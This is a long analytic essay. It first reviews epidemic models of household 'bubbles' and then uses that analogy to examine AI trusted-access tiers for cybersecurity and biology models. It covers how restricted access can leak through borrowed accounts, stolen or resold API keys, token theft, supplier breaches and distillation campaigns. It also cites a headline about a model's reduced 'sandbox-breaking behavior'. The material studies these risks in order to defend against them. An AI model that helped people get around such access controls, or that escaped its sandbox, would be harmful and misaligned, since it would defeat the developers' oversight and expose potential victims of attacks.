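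Leng and colleagues compared universal pairing with three alternatives. In one, nobody gained any contacts. In the other two, people gained as many infectious contacts as they would have had in a bubble, but with random members of the population. These random contacts stayed the same throughout in one alternative and changed with every round of infection in the other.

Over roughly the second month of the policy, bubbles led to 42.4% fewer deaths than random contacts that changed and 30.9% fewer than random contacts that stayed fixed. But infections and deaths were both higher than with no extra contacts, and the reproduction number rose to 1.02, just enough for the epidemic to grow.

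Bubbles did better than random contacts because some contacts within a bubble are redundant. Each person had the same number of chances to infect others in both cases. But in a bubble, two infected members of one household may both expose the same person in another household, and only one of them can infect that person.

The advantage was small when few households took part. If only households with children under ten paired up, deaths were 8.1% lower than with changing random contacts and 4.2% lower than with fixed ones. But the reproduction number rose only to 0.89, so the outbreak still shrank.

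### The same amount of contact, arranged differently

In *Temporal clustering of social interactions trades-off disease spreading and knowledge diffusion*, Cencetti, Lucchini and colleagues (2023) also kept the total number of contacts fixed. They simulated 680 people in ten groups and replaced contacts between groups with contacts within them. Their settings imply that the share of contacts inside a group rose from about 35% to about 96%.

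Without bubbles, more than half the population was infected at once at the peak. Bubbles lowered that peak, but quarantining the traced contacts of known cases lowered it further, to 27%. But quarantine also confined about 31% of the population at least once while they were healthy.

In all these simulations, some infected people were identified and lost all their contacts for a while. But in the bubbles of the 2021 simulations, infected people who complied saw more of their group than before.

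The University of Oxford's *Oxford study proposes new strategies for social distancing* (2020) describes how Per Block, Melinda Mills and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which contacts to give up. People could keep to others who were similar to them, such as neighbours, drop acquaintances who didn't know their other contacts, or keep meeting the same few people, as in a bubble. All three slowed the disease more than reducing contact at random, and repeated contact with the same people worked best.

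This doesn't contradict the 2021 result, because Block and colleagues treated the bubble as a way of reducing contact, which the 2021 bubbles were not.

### When a few people are much more infectious

So far, people have differed in how active they are. Nielsen, Simonsen and Sneppen (2021), in *COVID-19 Superspreading Suggests Mitigation by Social Network Modulation*, studied a disease for which people differ in how infectious they are once infected. In their main case, the most infectious 10% of people cause about 80% of infections, in line with estimates for COVID-19.

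People in this model spend the same total time with others however many contacts they have, so someone with fewer contacts sees each of them more often. Let r be the number of people an infected person would infect if they never met anyone twice. With only c different contacts, all susceptible, they infect each one with probability 1 − e^(−r/c), and the average number of infections is

c(1 − e^(−r/c))

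The table applies this formula to a simplified population in which one person in ten has an r of 20 and the other nine have an r of about 0.56, for an average of 2.5. The middle column shows a population in which everyone has an r of 2.5.

| Different contacts per person | Average infections, everyone equally infectious | Average infections, one in ten very infectious |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 2.50 |
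| 20 | 2.35 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 2.21 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 0.96 |

A very infectious person limited to ten contacts causes about 8.6 infections instead of 20, because they run out of people to infect. The limit makes almost no difference to a mildly infectious person, who would rarely have infected more than one person without it. It still cuts the average sharply, without anyone having to identify the very infectious people, because those few cause most of the spread.

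Arranging the contacts in groups helps further, because if one of the ten people is also very infectious, most of the people they meet have already been exposed. Nielsen and colleagues found that grouping generally reduced total infections, especially when infectiousness varied widely between people.

Sneppen, Nielsen and colleagues (2021), in *Overdispersion in COVID-19 increases the effectiveness of limiting nonrepetitive contacts*, tested a similar idea on a million simulated people, who divided their contact time equally among a small group such as a household, a larger fixed group such as a workplace, and random encounters. Without restrictions, 90% of them caught the disease. Ending all random encounters once 1% had been infected reduced the total to 57% if everyone was equally infectious and to 15% if infectiousness was very uneven. Uneven infectiousness did not similarly increase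 the benefit of ending contact in the larger fixed groups instead.

These numbers don't apply to a population with uneven activity. Activity counts twice in the reproduction number because more active people are more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on. Infectiousness counts only once, since someone who sheds a lot of virus is no more likely than others to catch it. Nielsen and colleagues make this point when they call very social people "superreceivers" as well as superspreaders.

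Sneppen and colleagues ran a version in which some people had more contact time than others, and ending random encounters was still by far the best policy. But they used an exponential distribution, for which √⟨a²⟩ is about 1.4 times the mean, so they tested much milder unevenness than in the 2021 example, where the ratio is 4.5.

### Choosing which households pair up

A government can also limit the risk by restricting who can form a bubble. *Household Bubbling Strategies for Epidemic Control and Social Connectivity* compares rules based on household size with rules based on the number of working members. In the model, only workers have contacts outside the home, so a family of four with one worker is no more dangerous to the rest of the population than a worker living alone.

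The figures below are for Argentina and assume that one infection in a household always spreads to all its members. The threshold is the probability of transmission per outside contact at which large outbreaks become possible, so a higher threshold is safer.

| Households that pair up | Threshold | People whose bubble grows | Average links inside a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | – | 5.4 |
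| Those with at most one worker | 0.194 | 41% | 9.7 |
| People living alone, each with a larger household | 0.189 | 26% | 7.4 |
| Those with at most two workers | 0.152 | 77% | 15.8 |
| Those of one or two people, each with a larger household | 0.146 | 74% | 13.7 |
| All | 0.122 | 100% | 21.4 |

Pairing households with at most one worker gives company to far more people than pairing up those who live alone, at a slightly lower risk. The same ranking held with census data from China, Israel and Spain. But this result depends on non-workers staying at home, and the risk could rise substantially if they went out.

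The formulas also show that pairing rules matter little when a few workers have very many outside contacts, because the threshold then depends almost entirely on those workers and hardly at all on what happens inside households. Similarly, in the 2021 simulations, the choice between the two policies mattered less when the most active people ignored both.

### Repeated contact with and without immunity

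Several of these results rely on recovered people staying immune. Sun, Baronchelli and Perra (2014), in *Contrasting Effects of Strong Ties on SIR and SIS Processes*, examined what happens when recovered people can be reinfected. In their activity-driven network, people remember whom they have contacted. Someone who has already contacted n people picks a partner at random with probability 1/(n + 1) and otherwise returns to one of the n. Everyone initiates as many contacts as they would without memory, but a growing share of them are with the same people.

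In the basic network, where partners are always random, a disease needs the same infectiousness to spread whether or not it leaves immunity. With memory, a disease that leaves immunity had to be roughly twice as infectious to spread as in the basic network, and it infected fewer people in total. A disease that people could catch again spread more easily with memory than without it.

The difference arises because a newly infected person keeps meeting the friend who infected them. If that friend is now immune, those meetings can't spread the disease, and it may die out before it reaches anyone else. If the friend can catch it again, the two can keep reinfecting each other until one of them passes it to somebody new. Even a weakly infectious disease can then survive in a close group.

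The effect reverses for a very infectious disease. Such a disease doesn't need a reservoir, and random meetings spread it to more people who don't have it yet.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on records of Twitter messages and physicists' co-authorships, comparing the real contacts with shuffled ones. For a disease that people can catch again, the results were similar to those in the artificial network. For a disease that leaves immunity, the real contact patterns reduced the number of people infected but did not clearly change how infectious the disease had to be to spread. The evidence is therefore stronger for the reduction in cases than for the doubling of that threshold.

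### How well real bubbles kept their boundaries

New Zealand provides the most direct evidence because it let households expand their bubbles in late April 2020 while other contact was still restricted. Long, Aikman and colleagues (2020) asked people about the first full week in *Living in Bubbles during the Coronavirus Pandemic*. About 26% said someone from outside their bubble had asked to spend time with them, and 7.5% of all respondents had met the person who asked.

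Leng and colleagues cite the 7.5% as the share of bubbles with outside contacts, but the true share is probably higher. The question did not cover meetings that respondents had suggested themselves, which people may be less willing to admit. It also left out work, though 34.5% of the respondents who had gone back to a workplace said they could not keep a safe distance from others there.

Some of the meetings were fairly safe, such as a conversation from opposite ends of a garden deck. But one participant admitted that her household's distanced visits had turned into hugs and shared food, and that she had lost count of the people in her bubble. Long and colleagues recruited through social media, and women and graduates were overrepresented, so the percentages only roughly represent the country.

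The rules left many bubbles partly open. *How big is your bubble?* (Kearns, Shortt and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 14,876 New Zealand bubbles, also recruited mostly online, during the strictest phase of the same lockdown. Four fifths were single households, but 45.3% included an essential worker. Each bubble's members left home about 13 times a week in total, most often for exercise.

For *Social mixing patterns in the UK*, Bridgen, Jewell and Read (2022) surveyed people in July and August 2020, when restrictions were looser. Two fifths of respondents belonged to a support bubble. The researchers did not report whether those bubbles stayed exclusive, but they did count how many people from other households each respondent talked to in a day. The average was 2.9, a third of respondents talked to none, and one talked to 130. Everyone who reported talking to more than 50 either worked in healthcare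 or went to a workplace in person.

Work may therefore have exposed more bubbles to outside contact than forbidden visits did. Leng and colleagues tested a far higher rate of rule-breaking than the New Zealand survey found, with half of the eligible households taking on a second partner household. The reproduction number still stayed below 1 if only single-person households, or only those with young children, were eligible. However, their main simulations left out key workers' higher risk of infection.

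### Three fair comparisons

Each of these studies holds something equal between a bubble and its alternative, and the choice largely decides the result.

In the main comparison in the 2021 simulations, people see outsiders equally often under both policies, but those in bubbles also see more of one another, so bubbles could hardly have done better. Leng and colleagues' comparison with an unchanged lockdown also holds outside contact equal.

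When total contact is equal, the two policies differ only in whom people meet. Bubbles usually do better in this comparison if immunity lasts, as they did in the studies by Leng and colleagues and by Cencetti and colleagues. This is the right comparison if people are going to meet anyway and a government can influence only whom they meet.

The third possibility is to compare the risk of policies that benefit participants equally. In the Argentine figures, pairing households that have at most two workers gives company to 77% of people, while pairing households of one or two people with larger households gives it to 74%. The first rule also has the higher threshold, so it gives more people company at less risk.

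Such a comparison requires a measure of benefit, and different measures can favour different policies. Cencetti and colleagues tracked how knowledge spreads through face-to-face meetings. In bubbles, people began learning from their own group during the epidemic, but knowledge from other groups took a long time to reach everyone. A bubble may be nearly as good as ordinary life for someone who wants company, but much worse for someone whose work depends on meeting new people.

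Even if bubbles benefit all their participants equally, other people may still bear the risk. When Leng and colleagues modelled a policy that let only families with children form bubbles, most of the resulting deaths were in households not allowed to form them.

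## How trusted-access programmes decide who gets what

OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed rules on who can join their access programmes and what a model will do for members. A tier could also change how much its members can use the model, but the two companies make much less use of that option. To see how the rules work, suppose an applicant is a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software and later joins a small penetration-testing firm, whose clients pay it to break into their systems and report the weak points.

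### Applying to OpenAI

The pilot OpenAI began in February 2026 has become Daybreak, which has two tiers. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments, in which a team may attack systems it owns or has permission to test. Everyone else has standard access, with the ordinary safeguards.

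The freelancer can apply only for Blue, because OpenAI takes Red applications only from organisations. She must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key whose credential can't be copied to another device, so a passkey saved on her phone doesn't count. She can verify her identity only after turning the setting on, and OpenAI then decides whether to approve her. If she later turns it off, she can lose her approval and may have to verify her identity again.

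The key makes a stolen password much less useful. It also makes the account awkward to lend to a friend, although the freelancer could still type in the friend's request herself.

Identity checks can also go wrong at the company's end. In a notice to users, OpenAI says it fixed a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It calls the problem its own error and tells those users how to reapply under the current requirements. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had admitted anyone it should have refused.

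Approval changes nothing until the freelancer switches Daybreak on for a request. Even then, the effect depends on the model she chooses.

| OpenAI model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
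| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue users who work inside an organisation with Red approval are the exception, as they also get fewer refusals from the three models in the second row. The freelancer has no such employer, so she can get more help from GPT-6 Sol but faces the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model.

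OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the programme's three levels of access in May. The levels differed mostly in what the model refused to do. The default version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published software flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote and documented one, but declined to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built a workflow for running the exploit against a live server and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI had trained that model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

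Once the researcher joins the penetration-testing firm, an administrator can apply for Red on the firm's behalf. Buying a contract from OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. If the firm is approved, an owner must then switch Red on for particular staff or for a named project in the API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model. The firm's default project is never eligible, which makes it harder to give the whole company access by accident.

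GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI first checks the firm's security setup, and API requests must come from network addresses on an approved list. A stolen API key would therefore not work from the thief's home, but it might work for someone who had broken into the firm's own network.

### Applying to Anthropic

Until October 2026, Anthropic gave cyberdefenders access by two routes. Project Glasswing offered Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program offered the less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three new tiers, all including Mythos. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd describes the change as a merger of the two routes.

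The table gives the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood in early December.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
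| Specialized Access | Attacking critical systems such as power grids in authorised tests, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The freelancer can apply for Defense Access with a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of her work. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. She needs multi-factor authentication, which must be phishing-resistant from December 15, 2026. If Anthropic approves her, access turns on automatically and covers only her.

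She can then use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for security work, but only for the tasks in her tier. Developing exploits still requires Red Team Access. OpenAI's Blue instead lowers safeguards on older models and keeps them in place on the newest. Neither approach is obviously stricter. Anthropic trusts an individual with a stronger model for a narrower set of tasks, and its filters have to distinguish those tasks from others.

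Her new firm has to show more. To get Red Team Access, it can offer an accreditation, membership of a recognised incident-response forum, or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Each must be in the firm's own name, so flaws she reported as a freelancer presumably wouldn't count. A small firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

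The firm also has to attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use, and restricts outgoing network connections. Anthropic's console can enforce some requirements. For example, a workspace (the part of an account to which an administrator assigns access) stays inactive until it meets the tier's rules on API keys. For the other requirements, Anthropic relies heavily on what the firm attests.

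While Anthropic considers the application, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. Once approved for Red Team Access, the firm can add only members of the team named in its application. Every administrator of the firm's account counts towards the 75-person limit, and if the firm exceeds that limit in the console, all its workspaces lose access until it removes somebody.

Specialized Access is harder to get. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation, and applicants have to explain which authorised work the Red Team tier still blocks. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power station, is not enough to qualify, because most operators are defending their systems and need only Defense Access.

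An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also explains why the company may turn an organisation down. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability to other uses, whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over access, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The company therefore assesses both the applicant and the people who might end up with the capability.

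No tier removes every restriction. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, along with any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI also keeps some safeguards for Red members.

### What members of Anthropic's programmes gain

The public model, Fable 5.2, blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 can do this work if the member's programme and tier allow it. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards would still apply to the penetration testers.

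The gap between the public and restricted models has been shrinking as the public models become less restricted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public could use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. In early tests of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The company considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If that is right, the drop came from blocking fewer harmless requests, and some defenders who needed a special tier in the summer no longer need one.

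Members gain from fewer safeguards on the cheaper models too. In Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%. In a protein-design test, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus 82.6%. A tier that covered only Opus 5.5 would still have given members much of the restricted capability, at least as these two tests measure it. A leak from such a tier could therefore matter nearly as much as a leak from one with Mythos.

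### Biology programmes

The companies say less about access for biologists. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, which also helped enrol the first participants. The programme lets professionals use Mythos with safeguards suited to research and development, while all other safeguards stay on. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, but by Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply to the programme directly.

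OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They apply through their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security and what they plan to do. Members get more detailed answers on topics that could be used for medicine or for harm, but the models still refuse to help with weapons. Freelance biology researchers, who work outside any institution, cannot join.

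### From dozens of members to hundreds

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview in April 2026. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) put Glasswing's first group at about 50, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Another 150 joined in June, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and reportedly NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

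OpenAI aimed for a larger programme from the start. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". In April its target was to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed its checks, but it expected to start with a limited group.

Counting organisations understates how many people can use a restricted model. Anthropic is moving Glasswing's existing members into Specialized Access for its newer models, and that tier allows each organisation 25 users. If 200 organisations filled every place, 5,000 people would have access at the highest tier. The real number may be quite different, since organisations can leave places empty and Anthropic has continued to admit new members.

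### The US government's list

The companies don't make all of these decisions alone. In July 2026 CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Trump administration had begun choosing which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, which doesn't rule out the government deciding who gets a model early.

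By September, a "trusted partner" programme let its members use the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described strong demand for places and confusion about membership. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials had completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

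In this kind of tier, a partner gets a model before everyone else, though possibly with the same safeguards everyone else will have later. Daybreak Red and Specialized Access differ because their restrictions on outsiders have no end date.

### The rule that closes the bubble

Trusted-access programmes use identity checks to decide who joins a tier, as households decide whom to invite into a bubble. These checks don't stop a member from helping outsiders afterwards. A rule that members keep the capability to themselves would be the equivalent of a bubble's rule against mixing with other households.

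OpenAI limits Daybreak to approved internal use. Members can't resell it, pass other people's requests through their account (proxying), build it into a product for customers, or give third parties access in any other way. Penetration testers may use it on a client's systems if the client has explicitly authorised the test, but they can't let the client use it. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

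Anthropic's tiers instead cover security work on a member's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug hunting. The penetration-testing firm works entirely for clients, so in addition to Red Team Access it needs a further approval for each service it offers.

Anthropic sorts those services by how much of the model the customer can reach:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and review the results. Customers get finished work, such as a report, and never see the raw output.
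- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these only at the Defense Access level.
- In an unconstrained product, customers might write their own instructions to the model. Anthropic doesn't yet allow these.

Anthropic reasons in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm, while one who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less to work with. Anthropic uses the same approach in its product Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. Any company on the Claude Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5.2 run those scans without joining the Cyber Verification Program.

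These services are openings that Anthropic has chosen to make, a little like leaving shopping on a neighbour's doorstep during a lockdown. They still carry some risk, because a report of a flaw shows its reader where the flaw is. If the scanned code is also in use elsewhere, a dishonest customer could use the report to attack other people, though the customer couldn't ask Mythos to write the attack.

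A ban on sharing also works better if somebody can notice when a member breaks it. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse, though some customers are exempt and can use Mythos with zero data retention. The company is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud infrastructure. By default, the customer carries out any human review. This protects confidential code, but it means that a colleague might review an employee who is sharing access.

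Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't by itself entitle a member to zero data retention. An organisation that already has zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

### Members can use the models as much as before

Access tiers change what a model will do for a member without requiring the member to use it less. Similarly, the social bubbles in the 2021 simulations redistributed contacts without reducing them.

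On subscription plans, the same usage rules apply to Mythos and Fable. Subscribers to Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on the two models combined, and can then buy more. Members can also pay double for a faster mode. OpenAI's tiers likewise differ in their models and safeguards. Its members must stay within their usual usage and budget limits, which approval for Red doesn't reduce.

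The limits of 75 and 25 users restrict how many people have access, but not how much each person uses the model. If each of 25 approved users ran ten AI agents around the clock, the agents would work 42,000 hours a week, as much as 8,400 people who each use a model for five hours a week. An organisation could do this without exceeding its user limit, and if it had Specialized Access, all those agents would work under the loosest safeguards that Anthropic offers.

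## What leaks from a restricted tier, and through whom

When a restricted tier leaks, an outsider may get access to the model, one of its outputs, the capability itself, or only the knowledge that something can be done. A developer can take back only some of these, so the danger of a leak depends on what got out.

### Four kinds of leak

Access can leak when an employee of the penetration-testing firm lends his account to a friend, or when a thief steals the firm's API key and sells it. The friend and the thief's customers all depend on the firm's account. Once somebody notices the leak, the developer can cut them all off by closing that account, but they keep any output they already have.

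The employee might instead send his friend an output, such as a working exploit or a description of an unpatched flaw. The developer can't take the output back, and the friend can forward it to others. The maker of the affected software can fix the flaw, but the fix only protects machines whose owners install it. Leaked instructions for making a dangerous pathogen have no comparable remedy.

A leak of the capability itself gives outsiders their own model. They might steal the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. A firm with restricted-tier access can't leak the weights because the model runs on servers the firm doesn't control. But a thief could use the firm's account for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copy may be weaker than the original, but its owner can alter it and give it away, and the developer can't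 switch it off.

The employee could also mention over dinner that the model had broken into a popular brand of router. His friend wouldn't learn how, but would know that the router had an exploitable flaw. That could be valuable to a skilled team with a good model of its own, but most people couldn't do much with it. Developers reveal this kind of information when they publish a model's test results, even if they withhold the model from everyone.

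| What leaks | Example | Can anyone revoke it? | Can the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A borrowed account or stolen key | Yes, the developer can | Yes, until the developer closes the account |
| Outputs | A working exploit | No, though a patch can make it useless | Yes |
| The capability itself | Stolen weights, or a rival model trained on outputs | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | News that a model broke into a product | No | Yes |

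Stolen access can lead to a second leak, because a thief who collects enough of the model's outputs can train a copy of it. The developer can prevent this by closing the account before the thief has enough outputs, but the thief keeps any already collected.

Thieves can steal weights whether or not a tier exists, so a tier doesn't add this risk. According to SecurityBrief US, Google has described thefts of proprietary models from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) describes how outside researchers used an AI agent in October 2026 to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach the weights.

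### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known leak from a restricted model involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg reported on April 21, 2026 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it earlier that month, and had used it regularly since. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Bloomberg cited documents and a person familiar with the matter, and the group was reportedly not using the model for cybersecurity.

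The group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed by Fortune (2026). Information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, also helped the group gain access. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access.

In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It said it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems. The details about the forum, the contractor and how the group used the model come from Bloomberg's sources rather than from Anthropic. Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller account since, so it is unclear how much the group used the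 model or when it lost access.

The incident is weaker evidence against tiers than it may seem. None of these reports traces the access to a company that Anthropic had admitted to the programme. A developer that withheld a model from all customers might still let suppliers work with it, so the same contractor could have been a way in even without tiers. However, the forum learned from the programme's announcement that the model existed and was worth finding. A developer could have avoided this by withholding the model and keeping quiet about it.

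Stricter vetting of members would not have helped either, because the group never applied. Limiting what each supplier could access and watching for unfamiliar users would have been more useful.

### Stolen and resold accounts

Outsiders can also buy access. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about a rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers were combining software designed for authorised security tests with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

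This is official evidence that attackers use resold access, though the NCSC mentions it alongside a legal alternative, open models. Anyone can download one, and there is no account for the developer to close. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that older models with weak safeguards had worked well enough for many attackers. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

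*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also stressed that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses. The agents' advantages were speed, persistence and low cost. An attacker who can already get into unpatched systems with a free model has little reason to pay for stolen access to Mythos. Leaks from a tier matter more for targets that keep their systems up to date, because an attacker then needs a flaw that nobody else has found.

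In *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), investigators at Google and its incident-response business Mandiant describe how the resale market works. LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to a large language model. In 2026 Mandiant responded to cases at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. The investigators say charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access (Muncaster, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, 2026).

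Some criminals specialise in breaking into companies and leave the selling to others, who run services that pool stolen access from many victims. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250, so Google's investigators believe Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

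One of Jet Night's suppliers used keys stolen from a single organisation to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The organisation was left with a bill of nearly $1 million, equal to a month's fees from about 16,000 Jet Night subscribers.

The service has announced several outages, which Markovic says probably happened because victims discovered the theft and revoked their keys. An access leak is easier to stop than the other kinds, since revoking one key can cut off every customer using it. But a service that pools access from many victims can switch to another key, and its customers keep the answers they have already received.

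Strong sign-in rules, such as OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key, stop some of these thefts, but thieves also steal the tokens that keep a user signed in. In one case, a fake portal tricked visitors into handing over active tokens, which let the thieves bypass passwords and multi-factor authentication.

None of the victims that Muncaster and Markovic describe is identified as a member of a trusted-access programme. The cases show that a market for stolen access exists and that one victim's access can be used heavily in an afternoon, but not how often members of a restricted tier lose their keys.

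### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is hard to police because each request can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account.

In June Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign. It said people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy office worker could easily match.

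By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges and targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. That total may overlap with the June figure, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice.

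The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory (2026). They named six companies and described a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. They also said companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers.

Attempts to extract models also come from outside China. Google blocked such attempts on its models throughout 2025, and ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that they came from private companies and researchers around the world.

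These figures come from the companies whose models were copied and from their government. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that they don't measure how widespread the practice is in China's AI industry. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much of Claude's skill a copy acquired.

Defences may have improved since. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. If a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges shrank by the same proportion, about 290,000 to 2.9 million would still get through. The number needed to copy a skill probably varies by skill.

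The 151-million-exchange operation copied Opus models that were public, so it could have happened even if all users had the same safeguards. A restricted tier would add a leak of this kind only if someone collected answers that the public version refuses to give. Identity checks would make it much harder to open 25,000 fake accounts in that tier, but one dishonest member could pass along requests for a whole team.

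A model trained on the restricted tier's answers could do more lasting damage than a stolen account. Anthropic warns that this kind of training, called distillation, lets other developers copy capabilities without building equally strong safeguards. If one of them released the copy as an open model, anyone could use it and nobody could revoke access.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

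Access programmes for AI are new, but Microsoft has shared dangerous information with vetted outsiders since 2008. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it tells security companies about flaws in its software before it discloses them publicly and releases the patches, so the companies can prepare protections for their customers. Members receive information about flaws rather than a tool for finding them, so MAPP is the nearest precedent for a restricted tier leaking outputs such as an exploit or the details of an unpatched flaw.

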